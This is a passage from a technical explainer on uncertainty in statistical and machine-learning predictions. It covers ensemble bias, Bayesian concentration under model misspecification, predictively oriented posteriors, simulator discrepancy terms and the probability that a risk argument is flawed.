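The reason lies in how such a network learns its noise variance. Training adjusts the variance to match the squared errors that the network actually makes, and those errors include the bias. On average the network learns

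s²(x) + (m(x) − f(x))²

instead of s²(x). In the taxi example, the five networks would learn a noise variance of 5. An analyst would read this as a noise variance of 5 and no model uncertainty, when the noise variance is really 1 and the other 4 is the networks' own error. The total is correct but the labels are wrong. The analyst might conclude that nobody can predict these trips any better and stop looking for a better model.

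Jiménez and colleagues put the bias at 0.147 on average for the ensemble with 100 training points. Squaring the bias, so that it has the same units as the variance, gives about 0.022, roughly three times the ensemble's variance of 0.007. With 500 points, the ratio was about 2.5.

Regularisation can cause a bias like this even when the model class isn't misspecified. A network this size may well be flexible enough to trace the whole curve, but early stopping, weight decay and dropout all keep it from fitting its training data too closely. They reduce the variance and increase the bias, so the networks' predictions differ less while their shared error grows.

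The noise estimate can also fail in the other direction. Tolloso and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks to predict the energies of molecules. These energies contain no noise, because a given method of calculation fixes each one exactly. After the networks were fine-tuned on a small set of high-quality energies, their predicted noise variance on unfamiliar configurations was between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error. Tolloso and colleagues suggest that the predicted variance follows the errors on the training examples, which shrink as the network fits them. The noise estimate includes bias only if the bias shows up in the training errors. Otherwise neither component of the uncertainty includes it, so the total is also too small.

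### A check on taxi data

Jiménez and colleagues repeated the comparison on records of New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. They divided 1.2 million training trips into 100 separate subsets of 12,067 and trained five networks on each. These 500 networks served as the reference distribution. The ensemble under test used 1% of the trips, about as many as one subset.

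The reference variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. The ensemble's variance averaged 0.0083, or 64% of the total and 86% of the procedural part. It was too low for about 80% of test trips according to the paper's text, or 70% according to one of its captions. These results fit the first finding better than the sine-curve averages do. The proportions depend on the design, though, since larger subsets would have made the data part smaller.

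Support for the second finding is weaker. Nobody knows the true noise in taxi trips, so Jiménez and colleagues used the noise estimate of five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips as a stand-in. The ensemble's average noise variance, 0.1222, differed from the stand-in by only 0.0004, though the difference was larger for trips where they estimated a high bias. The stand-in comes from networks of a similar kind, so any shared error that remains after training on the extra data would inflate both estimates, and the comparison would not reveal it.

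### Whether resampling fills the gap

Bootstrap ensembles did not capture the variance due to the training data in these experiments, although they should, since their members train on different resamples. Their variance on the sine curve was 0.006 with 100 points and 0.003 with 500, slightly below that of the seed ensemble. On the taxi data it was 0.0082, practically the same as the seed ensemble's. Jiménez and colleagues point to the limits of resampling a finite dataset. Resampling didn't remove the bias either, which was still 0.125 on the sine curve with 100 points.

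Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more optimistic about seed ensembles. They gave every training example a random weight instead of leaving some out, trained many seeds on each weighted dataset, and separated the disagreement due to the data from the disagreement due to the seed. The data part was about 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on a set of news articles and 66% on a set of 900 images of skin lesions, so varying the seed alone captured most of the disagreement on these tasks.

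Dataset size may explain some of the difference between studies. Bagging helped far more than averaging over seeds on Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry datasets, which were all small. In any case, Jain and Bates's theory assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, and their experiments divide up only the variance. A seed ensemble could still miss the bias even if it captured all the variance.

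### When the reported spread can be trusted

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that a model's estimate of how uncertain its probabilities are can be trustworthy if the model meets a testable condition. The argument covers questions with two possible answers and models that produce a set of probabilities for each input, such as one from each member of an ensemble. Hoarau calls such a model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same set, the observed frequency of an answer equals the average probability the set gives it.

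For example, suppose that an ensemble of three gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to many different inputs. The condition holds if the event happens for 60% of them. Hoarau proves that the average squared distance between the members' probabilities and the observed frequency is

(frequency − average probability)² + variance between members.

The condition makes the first term zero, so the variance between members equals their average squared error around the frequency. Here that variance is about 0.007.

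This is the earlier decomposition with a different definition of the truth. Jiménez and colleagues compare the average model with p*(y|x) at each input, whereas Hoarau compares it with the average of p*(y|x) over all inputs that receive the same set of probabilities. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 for half of the inputs in the example and 0.3 for the other half. The overall frequency is 0.6, so the ensemble passes Hoarau's test. Yet the average prediction is off by 0.3 at every input, and the squared bias of 0.09 is more than thirteen times the variance.

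Hoarau acknowledges the different definition and considers the two results complementary. In his summary, the other paper holds that epistemic uncertainty "globally cannot" be estimated because of bias, while he argues that models "locally can" be trusted if they meet the condition. "Locally" is slightly misleading, because the guarantee applies to a group of inputs, not to each one. For example, ten copies of the forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain every morning would pass the test with zero variance.

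The papers also differ in what they check. Jiménez and colleagues check whether the variance matches the variation that new datasets and new training runs would produce. Hoarau takes the set of probabilities as given and checks it against outcomes, so a model can pass his test without representing the variation that new datasets would produce.

The test can still catch some errors that disagreement between members can't, because it uses observed outcomes. If every member gives a probability of 0.9 and the event happens 60% of the time, the variance between members is zero, but the squared gap between the prediction and the observed frequency is 0.09, so the model fails.

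Hoarau also proves that when a model meets the condition, the variance between its members gives no information about the answer beyond what their average provides. This supports Cho's decision to keep the average and ignore the variance, provided the condition holds.

The condition is hard to check because few inputs receive exactly the same set of probabilities. Hoarau groups similar sets and measures the average squared discrepancy. On CIFAR-10, turned into ten yes-or-no tasks, this error was at most 0.01 for seed ensembles, but an error of 0.01 can correspond to a gap of ten percentage points. The tasks were also easy in one respect, because always answering "no" is right 90% of the time. The seed ensembles were right 88% to 92% of the time.

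### Reading the estimates as lower bounds

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds on what better data or a better model could remove. This follows from the decomposition, because the procedural part of the variance can't exceed the whole variance, which can't exceed the variance plus the squared bias. Strong disagreement between retrained models is therefore a reason for caution, but the models can also agree closely when epistemic uncertainty is high.

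A correct lower bound can still give almost no information. In Young's example, where every training example has input 0 and the question is about input 1, well-trained models would all converge on the same 50–50 forecast, so their disagreement would fall to zero even though the answer remained completely unknown.

The bound is also not guaranteed for a particular ensemble, because the inequality holds on average over datasets. For 20% to 30% of the taxi trips, the ensemble's variance was above the reference value. Young also analyses ensembles of networks that fit their training data exactly. The variance between members is then α² times a quantity that depends on the inputs, where α sets the scale of the random starting parameters. Doubling α therefore quadruples the variance without any change in the training data.

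Other methods overshoot by far more. On the sine curve with 100 points, two approximations to Bayesian averaging gave average variances of 2.1 and 4.2, compared with 0.041 for the reference distribution. Jiménez and colleagues write that the estimates of all the methods they tested fell below the reference, but these two averages, from their own results, are well above it. The advice is a sound rule of thumb for seed and bootstrap ensembles but isn't safe to apply generally.

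They also recommend using several methods and assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. In the taxi example, records of similar trips would average about 10 minutes, and the 2-minute error would be obvious. For a route with no records, someone who knows the city might still notice that 12 minutes is too long, but a sixth network trained the same way would probably predict 12 again.

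## Why more data can make a wrong model more certain

A Bayesian average over parameter settings is another way to build p(y|x), and like the retrained ensembles, it can miss a bias that all its members share. If the model class is misspecified, the weight usually concentrates on a single wrong model as data accumulate, and p(y|x) narrows to that model's own distribution, p_f(y|x).

### The posterior predictive distribution

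Write θ for one setting of the parameters and p_θ(y|x) for the distribution that the model gives under that setting. The modeller first chooses a prior π(θ), which assigns a plausibility to each setting before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that the setting gave to the n observed answers, and rescales the result:

π(θ|D) = π(θ) Π p_θ(y_i|x_i) / ∫ π(θ′) Π p_θ′(y_i|x_i) dθ′.

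This is the posterior. Averaging the predictions of all settings with these weights gives the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y|x) = ∫ p_θ(y|x) π(θ|D) dθ.

With little data, many parameter settings fit about equally well, so the average of their predictive distributions can be much wider than any one of them. As data accumulate, fewer settings keep noticeable weight in that average.

Whether this narrowing is welcome depends on how the models relate to the true distribution p*. The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three cases. In the M-closed case, one of the models is true, but nobody knows which. In the M-completed case, none of them is true, but the analyst has one model that represents every uncertainty they can think of and trusts it as a stand-in for the truth. In the M-open case, none of them is true and the analyst has no such stand-in. In *Comments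 on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, the statistician Aki Vehtari calls the M-closed case rare and says he mostly assumes the M-open one.

In the M-closed case, the analyst wants the posterior to narrow because it concentrates on the true parameter (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). Narrowing becomes a problem when there is no true parameter.

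### How one model takes all the weight

Suppose that the average log score of f1 on past questions was better than that of f2 and f3 by 0.01. If the prior weights are equal, each model's posterior weight after n questions is proportional to exp(−n × its average log score). After 100 questions, f1 has a weight of 0.58 and the other two have 0.21 each. After 1,000 questions, the odds of f1 against either other model are e^10, or about 22,000 to one. The Bayesian average is now practically identical to f1, and it again excludes answers B and C from the plausible ones.

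The weights depend only on how the models compare with one another, so f1 would get the same weight even if all three were terrible. Vehtari warns that methods designed for the M-closed case will eventually give a weight of 1 to the model closest to the truth, even if that model is very far from it.

The same thing happens with infinitely many settings. As n grows, the average log score of a setting θ approaches its expected value,

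H(p*) + KL(p*, p_θ).

The entropy H(p*) is the same for every parameter setting, so the ranking depends only on each setting's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution p*. The closest setting's lead in total log score grows in proportion to the number of observations n, while the prior stays fixed.

Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, without assuming that the model is correct. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended this to very flexible classes, such as those containing all smooth curves. Their results require that the prior put enough probability near the closest member and that the class not be too complex, and they show how these two conditions determine the speed of concentration. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On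 Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that giving some prior probability to every neighbourhood of the closest member is not enough to guarantee concentration.

If several models in the family are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never converge, as Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. In a simple case, there are only two models, normal distributions with variance 1 and means −3 and 3, and half of the data come from each. Neither model is better, but the log odds between them are six times the sum of the observations, which follows a random walk. After 100 observations, there is about a 99% chance that one model has more than 95% of the weight. Which model that is depends on chance, and the favored model will keep switching as more data arrive.

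### Two humps and one bell curve

Now let the class contain every normal distribution N(θ, 1), with variance 1 and any mean θ. The data still come half from N(−3, 1) and half from N(3, 1), so a histogram has two humps with almost nothing between them. This example has no input x.

The expected log score of N(θ, 1) is

½ log(2π) + ½ E[(y − θ)²] = 0.92 + ½(10 + θ²),

because the data have mean 0 and variance 10. The best setting is θ = 0, with a score of 5.92. Setting θ = 3 would describe half of the data perfectly, but its score is 10.42, because it gives the other half almost no probability. The winner is therefore a bell curve in the gap between the humps, where there are hardly any data.

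With a wide prior, the posterior after n observations is close to normal, centered on the sample mean with variance 1/n. The posterior predictive distribution has a variance of about 1 + 1/n, so after 1,000 observations it is almost exactly N(0, 1). That distribution assigns a probability of about 4.6% to values beyond ±2, where about 84% of the data lie. Its 95% prediction interval contains about 15% of new observations.

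The forecast would have been better without any data. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the predictive distribution before the first observation is N(0, 101), with an expected log score of 3.28. After one observation the expected score rises to 6.24, and with further data it falls only to 5.92. The early forecast was vague but gave both humps a reasonable probability, because uncertainty about θ spread it widely. The data removed that uncertainty. For comparison, p* scores 2.11.

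The posterior does get the mean right, since the mean of the data is 0. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors in a regression can still recover the true curve. A model whose predictive distribution is badly wrong may therefore work well for a user who needs only the average outcome.

Even the uncertainty about the mean is wrong. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the posterior's spread no longer matches how much the estimate would vary between datasets. In this example, the sample mean has a variance of 10/n across datasets, ten times the posterior variance. A 95% interval for θ therefore contains 0 in only about 46% of large datasets.

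### Raising the likelihood to a power

One common remedy is to trust the data less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, usually between 0 and 1:

π_w(θ|D) ∝ π(θ) [Π p_θ(y_i)]^w.

With w = 0.1, ten observations count as much as one did before. The posterior variance in the two-hump example becomes about 1/(wn), or 10/n, which is the variance needed for the interval for θ. Jewson notes that a single w generally cannot give the right variance for every parameter of a larger model.

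Tempering helps the prediction much less. The predictive variance becomes about 1 + 1/(wn). With w = 0.1, this is 1.01 after 1,000 observations instead of 1.001, so the forecast is still essentially N(0, 1). Any fixed w above zero eventually leads to the same false certainty, because the lead of the closest setting still grows in proportion to n, only more slowly. At w = 0.1, getting there takes ten times as much data.

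An analyst could shrink w as the data grow. If wn stays at 0.1, the posterior never concentrates, and with the same prior the prediction settles near N(0, 10.1). Its score of 2.57 is much better than 5.92, but the prediction still has a single peak at 0, where its density is about 28 times the true density. The right amount of tempering also depends on the model's error, which the analyst doesn't know. If the data had come from N(0, 1), the same rule would have kept the forecast far too wide, however much data arrived.

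### Scoring the average

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the quantity that the weights are meant to optimise. Their starting point is a known result that Jewson also uses to justify Bayesian updating with a wrong model. Among all distributions Q over the parameters, the ordinary posterior is the one that minimises

−(1/n) Σ ∫ log p_θ(y_i) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, π)/n.

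The first term is the average of each setting's log score, weighted by Q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and it shrinks as n grows. On its own, the first term is smallest when Q puts all its weight on the best-scoring setting, because giving weight to a worse setting raises the average.

The predictively oriented posterior, or PrO posterior, minimises

−(1/n) Σ log ∫ p_θ(y_i) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, π)/n.

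This version averages the predictions of all the settings before taking the logarithm, instead of after, so it scores the combined forecast that a user would receive. A setting that predicts poorly on its own can get weight by covering data that the others miss.

Suppose that there is a single observation, y = 3, and that Q puts half of its weight on θ = −3 and half on θ = 3. The log scores are 18.92 for θ = −3 and 0.92 for θ = 3. Their average is 9.92, which is worse than the 5.42 for θ = 0. But the averaged forecast has a density of about 0.2 at y = 3, so its log score is only 1.61. One good model in the average is enough to give the observation a reasonably high density, although giving that model only half of the weight raises the log score by log 2, or 0.69.

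The table shows the expected value of the first term for three choices of Q when the data have two humps.

| Weights on θ | Average of the scores (Bayes) | Score of the average (PrO) |
|---|---|---|
| All on 0 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| Half on −3, half on 3 | 10.42 | 2.11 |
| Bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 3 | 10.42 | 2.57 |

The Bayesian objective ranks the first row higher, and the PrO objective ranks the second higher, because its averaged forecast is p*. With a finite dataset, the penalty spreads each half of the weight into a small clump around −3 or 3. Tempering only multiplies the first term of the Bayesian objective by w, which leaves its ranking unchanged. *A hands-on introduction to predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, 2026) explains that this is why a whole family of generalised posteriors, including tempered ones, still collapses onto one value.

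Vehtari recommends a related method, Bayesian stacking, for averaging a short list of models in the M-open case. Stacking uses the models' predictions for left-out observations to choose all the weights jointly, taking into account how those predictions differ. The PrO posterior extends the idea of optimising the combined forecast to all the settings of one model.

McLatchie and colleagues prove three results that hold under technical conditions and for large enough datasets. If the class contains the truth, the PrO posterior does worse on average than its ordinary counterpart by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero. If the class is wrong but some average of its members is closer to the truth than any single member, the PrO forecast is strictly better on average. If some average equals the truth, as in the two-hump example, the PrO forecast converges to it.

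### Computing the weights

The PrO posterior generally has no explicit formula. McLatchie and colleagues approximate it with a set of particles, each representing one setting of the parameters. The particles start as random draws from the prior. At every step, each one moves in a direction that improves the score of the combined forecast, with a pull towards the prior and some random noise.

For the log score, an observation's pull on a particle is proportional to the probability that the particle gives it, divided by the average probability that the other particles give it, so observations that the others predict well have less influence. In the two-hump example, if most particles are near 3, the observations near −3 pull hardest on the particles that give them appreciable probability. Ordinary Bayesian sampling does not divide by this average, and every observation pulls the particles towards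 the same compromise.

McLatchie's tutorial has a similar example with 1,000 observations, about 20% from a hump at −2 and 80% from one at 2. The closest single model would have its mean at 1.2. Twenty particles starting from a prior centred on 0 split into two groups and reproduce both humps. The example uses a different score, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares forecast samples with the data.

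### Experiments with real and simulated data

The simplest classification test in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* uses 1,000 random points in a square. Points in the top-left quarter always have label 0, and points in the bottom-right always have label 1. In the other two quarters, the label is a coin flip. The model is logistic regression, which can draw only one straight boundary between the labels. The ordinary posterior concentrates on one line and gives confident predictions for many points whose labels are coin flips. The PrO posterior has several modes. Averaging two sharp boundaries, one vertical and one horizontal, gives the right probabilities everywhere, because their predictions agree in the predictable quarters and disagree in the others. The PrO forecast came close to the true distribution, but McLatchie and colleagues had designed the problem so that an average could match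 it.

The golf data record 5,988 putts by professionals, and a logistic model predicts success from distance. The ordinary posterior for the effect of distance is narrow, while the PrO posterior has two peaks. McLatchie and colleagues suggest that there may be two groups of golfers, one of them better at long putts. The data cannot confirm this, because each putt enters the calculation only through its distance and outcome. The score therefore depends only on the average success probability at each distance, and two groups of golfers could produce exactly the same averages as one group with a differently shaped curve. The two peaks are better evidence against the logistic curve than for any particular replacement.

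A similar caution applies to house prices in 506 Boston census tracts, where θ multiplies the average price in the neighbouring tracts. The PrO posterior puts most of its weight on θ between 0.8 and 1.0, and a smaller part between 1.2 and 1.4 to account for expensive tracts surrounded by cheaper ones. It also predicts left-out tracts better than the ordinary posterior. But the dataset records all prices above $50,000 as $50,000, which creates a second hump in the prices there. The posterior's smaller peak may partly reflect this cap, so it helps to predict the recorded prices but not necessarily what houses cost.

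The largest test used about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. A regression with 21 parameters predicted each object's redshift, the stretching of its light towards longer wavelengths, from its brightness and colours. Most redshifts are low, but a long tail of high values is wider than the model can represent. In ten-fold cross-validation, the ordinary posterior's intervals were overconfident at stated coverages above 90%. The PrO intervals were much closer to their stated coverage, and PrO also had a better log score. This is the most useful of the four results for someone who wants a realistic p(y|x), because the data are real and were not designed to suit the method. However, both methods used the same simple class of models, and a more flexible regression might have removed the problem.

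### Where a better average still fails

Averaging distributions can widen a forecast but can't make it narrower than every distribution in the average. Any average of N(θ, 1) distributions has a variance of 1 plus the variance of θ, so its variance is at least 1. If the true distribution is N(0, 0.25), the best average is N(0, 1) alone. It assigns a probability of 32% to values beyond ±1, where only 4.6% of the data lie, and more data won't correct this underconfidence.

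In this case the PrO posterior collapses onto one wrong model, just as the ordinary posterior does. McLatchie and colleagues say in their introduction that this collapse happens only when the model class contains the truth, but their later definitions allow for this exception, which they call trivial misspecification. So several separate peaks are a sign that no single setting fits, but the posterior can also have a single narrow peak when the model is wrong.

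Under Bayes' rule, the posterior can serve as the prior for the next observation, and updating on two batches in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. The PrO posterior can't be updated this way because the value of one setting depends on what all the others cover, so the analyst has to go back to the full dataset when a new observation arrives.

The guarantees are weaker in another way when the model is correct. To prove their results, McLatchie and colleagues multiply the score by roughly √n, whereas Bayes' rule uses n. In standard cases, the guaranteed parameter error then shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, 10,000 observations would give a guaranteed error of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

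Computation is the most serious practical obstacle. The main experiments used 16 to 256 particles and up to 10,000 steps, for models with at most a few dozen parameters. McLatchie and colleagues say that simple implementations are infeasible for high-dimensional problems and need careful tuning. A neural network can have billions of parameters, and each particle would be a full copy of the network.

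### Changing the model

Many Bayesians would reply that the two-hump example calls for a different model, not a different posterior. Kelly and colleagues describe the usual workflow, in which the modeller starts with a simple model, fits it, checks it and expands it where it fails. One standard tool is the posterior predictive check, in which the modeller simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one.

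The check is decisive here because the fitted model would produce about five values beyond ±2 in 100 observations, and the data contain about 84. A modeller could then switch to a class of two-component mixtures with unknown means and weights. That class contains p*, so the problem becomes M-closed and the ordinary posterior predictive distribution converges to p*. The modeller can still update on one observation at a time. The reply is convincing for this example, where the PrO posterior's main advantage is that it finds the two humps without anyone having to look for them.

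The check works only if the modeller compares the right feature. Comparing means would have revealed no problem, since both the model and the data have a mean of 0. In one dimension a histogram shows the problem, but with hundreds of inputs there may be no plot that shows it. For a trained classifier, the mismatch could occur only for an unusual combination of inputs that nobody thought to examine.

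A better model also has drawbacks. McLatchie and colleagues point out that a mixture with M components has M times as many parameters, and the modeller needs priors for the number of components and their weights. The parameters may also lose their meaning. In the golf model, one number describes how the odds of success change with distance, and the PrO posterior keeps that interpretation. Kelly and colleagues warn that adding complexity indiscriminately can obscure what a model was meant to explain.

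Jewson accepts that a better-specified model would remove many of these problems but adds that even very complex models can be misspecified. The modeller can check and revise the model only until time, data or ideas run out, and the posterior for the final model will concentrate just as the first one did. The width of that posterior reflects only uncertainty about θ within the final model class. Any remaining doubt about the class has to enter the forecast another way, for example through an explicit discrepancy term.

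## Adding uncertainty from outside the model

A modeller who doubts the whole model class can either add a term to the forecast for the gap between the model's output and reality, or mix the model's distribution with another that applies if the model fails. Either way, the extra uncertainty has to come from the modeller's judgement or a record of past errors, because no model in the class represents it.

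### A term for the gap

The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the discrepancy term in 2001. They had in mind simulators, which are programs that use scientific laws to compute how a physical system will behave. They wrote an observation as

y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where η(x, θ) is the simulator's output for input x and parameters θ. The discrepancy δ(x) is the gap that remains between this output and reality when θ has its true value. Noise differs from one measurement to the next, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. The discrepancy is the same every time, so averaging leaves it in place. The simulator's output plus noise is the model's own distribution, p_f(y|x), and uncertainty about δ widens it into p(y|x).

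*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) uses the example of a simple machine that turns effort x into work. An ideal machine would produce 0.65x. Friction and other losses reduce the true output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), but the simulator leaves them out and computes θx. Even with θ at its true value of 0.65, the simulator's output is too high by 0.03 at x = 1, by 0.43 at x = 4 and by 0.90 at x = 6. The observations cover x from 0.2 to 4. The modeller wants to learn θ, the machine's efficiency at low effort, and to predict the output at x = 6, where the true output is 3.0.

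### The machine without δ

If the modeller leaves out δ, learning θ means fitting a straight line through the origin. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, calculate that its slope is 0.566 with unlimited data. Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, simulated 60 observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and obtained a 95% interval for θ of 0.56 to 0.57. Ignoring noise, this gives a forecast of 3.36 to 3.42 for x = 6, which misses the true output by six times the interval's width.

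More observations only narrow the interval around the wrong value, as happens with any misspecified posterior. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, fitted noisier observations with x between 0.1 and 4. With 11 observations, the estimate of θ was 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which put it three standard deviations from the true value. With 91, it was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, nearly seven standard deviations from the true value. The estimate also depends on the range of x observed. With unlimited data, it would be 0.605 for x between 0.1 and 2, but 0.529 for x between 2 and 6.

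O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. A slightly wrong simulator, given 91 observations of the early heating, predicted that the temperature would peak at time 5.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The true peak was at 2.24.

### The machine with δ

Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over curves, so that they didn't have to assume a particular shape for it. The modeller chooses an average curve, usually zero everywhere, and a function k(x, x′) that specifies how closely the values of δ at two inputs vary together. The total errors of two observations, at x and x′, have covariance k(x, x′). Neighbouring observations have almost the same δ, so a hundred of them carry little more information about θ than a few do. Woody and colleagues estimated that the errors of their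 60 observations were so strongly correlated that the observations carried only as much information as about 1.4 independent ones.

When Woody and colleagues added a δ of this kind to the machine, the 95% interval for θ became ten times as wide, running from 0.48 to 0.58, but still excluded the true value of 0.65. The estimate also got worse. Li and Xiong report 0.535 for 31 observations and 0.533 for 61, both further from the truth than the plain line's 0.566. This is probably because a smooth δ can absorb a constant offset with little penalty. The line then no longer has to match the height of the curve, so θ moves towards the curve's average slope, which is about 0.536 between x = 0.2 and x = 4.

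Adding δ to the model does, however, greatly improve predictions within the range of the data. At x = 1.5 the true output is 0.907, and the plain line gives 0.849, an error almost six times the noise in Woody and colleagues' simulation. With δ in the model, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan predict correctly within this range, and O'Hagan adds that these predictions improve with more data.

Beyond the data, δ gradually returns to its prior mean of zero, so the centre of the forecast returns to θx. At x = 6, the interval for θ gives a range of 2.88 to 3.48, even before adding the spread of δ. This includes the true output of 3.0, and O'Hagan finds the prediction acceptable there but worse at larger x. At x = 20, the same interval for θ gives 9.6 to 11.6, while the true output is 6.5.

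### Why the data can't separate δ from θ

For any value of θ, some curve δ makes the sum θx + δ(x) match reality exactly. At x = 4, for example, the true output is 2.17, which the sum equals if θ = 0.65 and δ(4) = −0.43, or if θ = 0.50 and δ(4) = +0.17. Unlimited data between x = 0.2 and x = 4 would determine the sum throughout that range, which is why interpolation works, but would not determine how much of it comes from θx and how much from δ(x).

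Only the priors on θ and δ favour one split over another. A prior centred on zero favours small discrepancies, but the true δ is always negative and grows steadily in magnitude with x. If the modeller chooses the prior for convenience, the estimate of θ reflects that choice.

One option is to define θ as the best-fitting value instead of trying to estimate a true one. Data can then determine θ, and the definition does no harm if the parameter is only there to tune the model. If θ is a physical quantity, however, the definition can be badly misleading. In one of Li and Xiong's examples, a simulator of a falling ball leaves out air resistance, and its best-fitting gravitational acceleration is 7.41, although the true value is 10.

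### What prior knowledge helps

An engineer who has never measured δ may still know that friction reduces output and matters little at low effort. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan expressed this as four conditions: δ and its slope are zero at x = 0, and δ is decreasing at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. Under these conditions, the estimates of θ rose to 0.641 with 31 observations and 0.638 with 61.

Li and Xiong make a weaker assumption, that the discrepancy at the true θ averages zero over some range of x. If that range covers all the data, the estimate is 0.574. If it covers only x between 0.2 and 1, where the losses are small, the estimate is 0.629. They can also recover 0.650 exactly by fixing the total discrepancy at −0.6035, but calculating that total requires already knowing θ.

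Woody and colleagues tried two methods that do not estimate δ. The first is the tempering described in the previous section, with a power of 1.4/60 to match the 1.4 independent observations. The second tunes the width of the interval on simulated datasets that include a plausible discrepancy. They assumed that the discrepancy was zero over the lowest third of the range and an unknown shift of up to 0.4 over the rest.

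| Method | 95% interval for θ | θx at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No δ | 0.56 to 0.57 | 3.36 to 3.42 |
| δ with a zero-mean prior | 0.48 to 0.58 | 2.88 to 3.48 |
| Tempered likelihood | 0.43 to 0.70 | 2.58 to 4.20 |
| Tuning with an assumed discrepancy | 0.58 to 0.70 | 3.48 to 4.20 |

The last two intervals contain the true value of 0.65, and the final one is less than half as wide as the tempered one because it uses more knowledge. Woody and colleagues admit that the final interval would have done poorly without good information about the discrepancy.

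The right-hand column shows that a more accurate θ doesn't necessarily give a better forecast. At x = 6, where the true value is 3.0, the true θ predicts 3.9 and the naive line predicts 3.4. The naive line is closer because its low slope partly compensates for the missing friction. To forecast correctly, someone who knows θ must also know that δ(6) is about −0.9. O'Hagan concludes that extrapolation needs good prior knowledge of δ outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

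Sometimes we know only that the simulator becomes less reliable as x grows. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) uses a prior that fixes δ at zero at x = 0 and lets its likely size increase with x, at a rate estimated from the data. The prior doesn't specify the sign of δ, but it makes forecasts wider farther from where the theory is sound.

### Testing the simulator and judging the rest

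The usual sign that a model needs a discrepancy term is a pattern in the residuals, the differences between observations and fitted values. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding one when residuals vary smoothly with the inputs. The residuals from the machine's best line are positive up to about x = 3 and negative above it. Noisy measurements make this pattern easy to miss, and O'Hagan remarks that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature in this machine.

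Experiments on the simulator can measure part of the discrepancy. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, call this part internal. They run the simulator many times at the same input while changing features that it normally holds fixed, such as the initial conditions, the precision of the equation solver or a parameter that might drift over time. The average shift and the variance of the outputs describe the internal discrepancy at that input. External discrepancy is everything such experiments can't measure, including the effects of processes that nobody thought to include, and they assess it by expert judgement. Retraining a neural network with new seeds resembles an internal experiment, because it varies only what the builder can vary.

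If a slower, more accurate simulator exists, modellers can compare it with the fast one. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, describes a method that runs both simulators on a set of training inputs, calculates the mean and covariance of the differences, and adds these to the measurement noise. The method has worked well in medical imaging. The differences do not include any error that the two simulators share, so the added noise does not allow for it.

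The crudest option is to add, say, a 10% error to every forecast. Goldstein and colleagues consider this far better than ignoring discrepancy, but point out that a simulator's approximations may be harmless for some inputs and serious for others. A flat 10% would then overstate the uncertainty for some inputs and understate it for others.

### The chance that an argument is wrong

A discrepancy term suits numerical outputs, where δ can be a few units up or down. It is awkward for a question such as whether a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, approach such questions by asking whether the argument behind a calculated probability is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report calculates P(X|A), but a government deciding whether to allow the experiment needs

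P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose the report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues assume that its argument has a 0.001 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.001. The sound case then contributes 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ and the flawed case 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the chance that the argument had been flawed would be 99.9%.

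The report's own calculation now hardly affects the total. If it had given a risk of one in a trillion, the total would still be one in a million. The total depends mostly on the product of two rough guesses, P(not A) and P(X|not A), and the second is harder to make. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A) may be tiny. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion, and if it were one in ten, the total would be one in ten thousand.

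Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, extra uncertainty might lower a risk as easily as raise it. But when the calculated probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so allowing for error raises the total, and it lowers the total when the calculated probability is close to one. A calculated risk of 10% would barely move in either direction, which is why they recommend the analysis mainly for events with very low probabilities and very high stakes.

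### How often arguments fail

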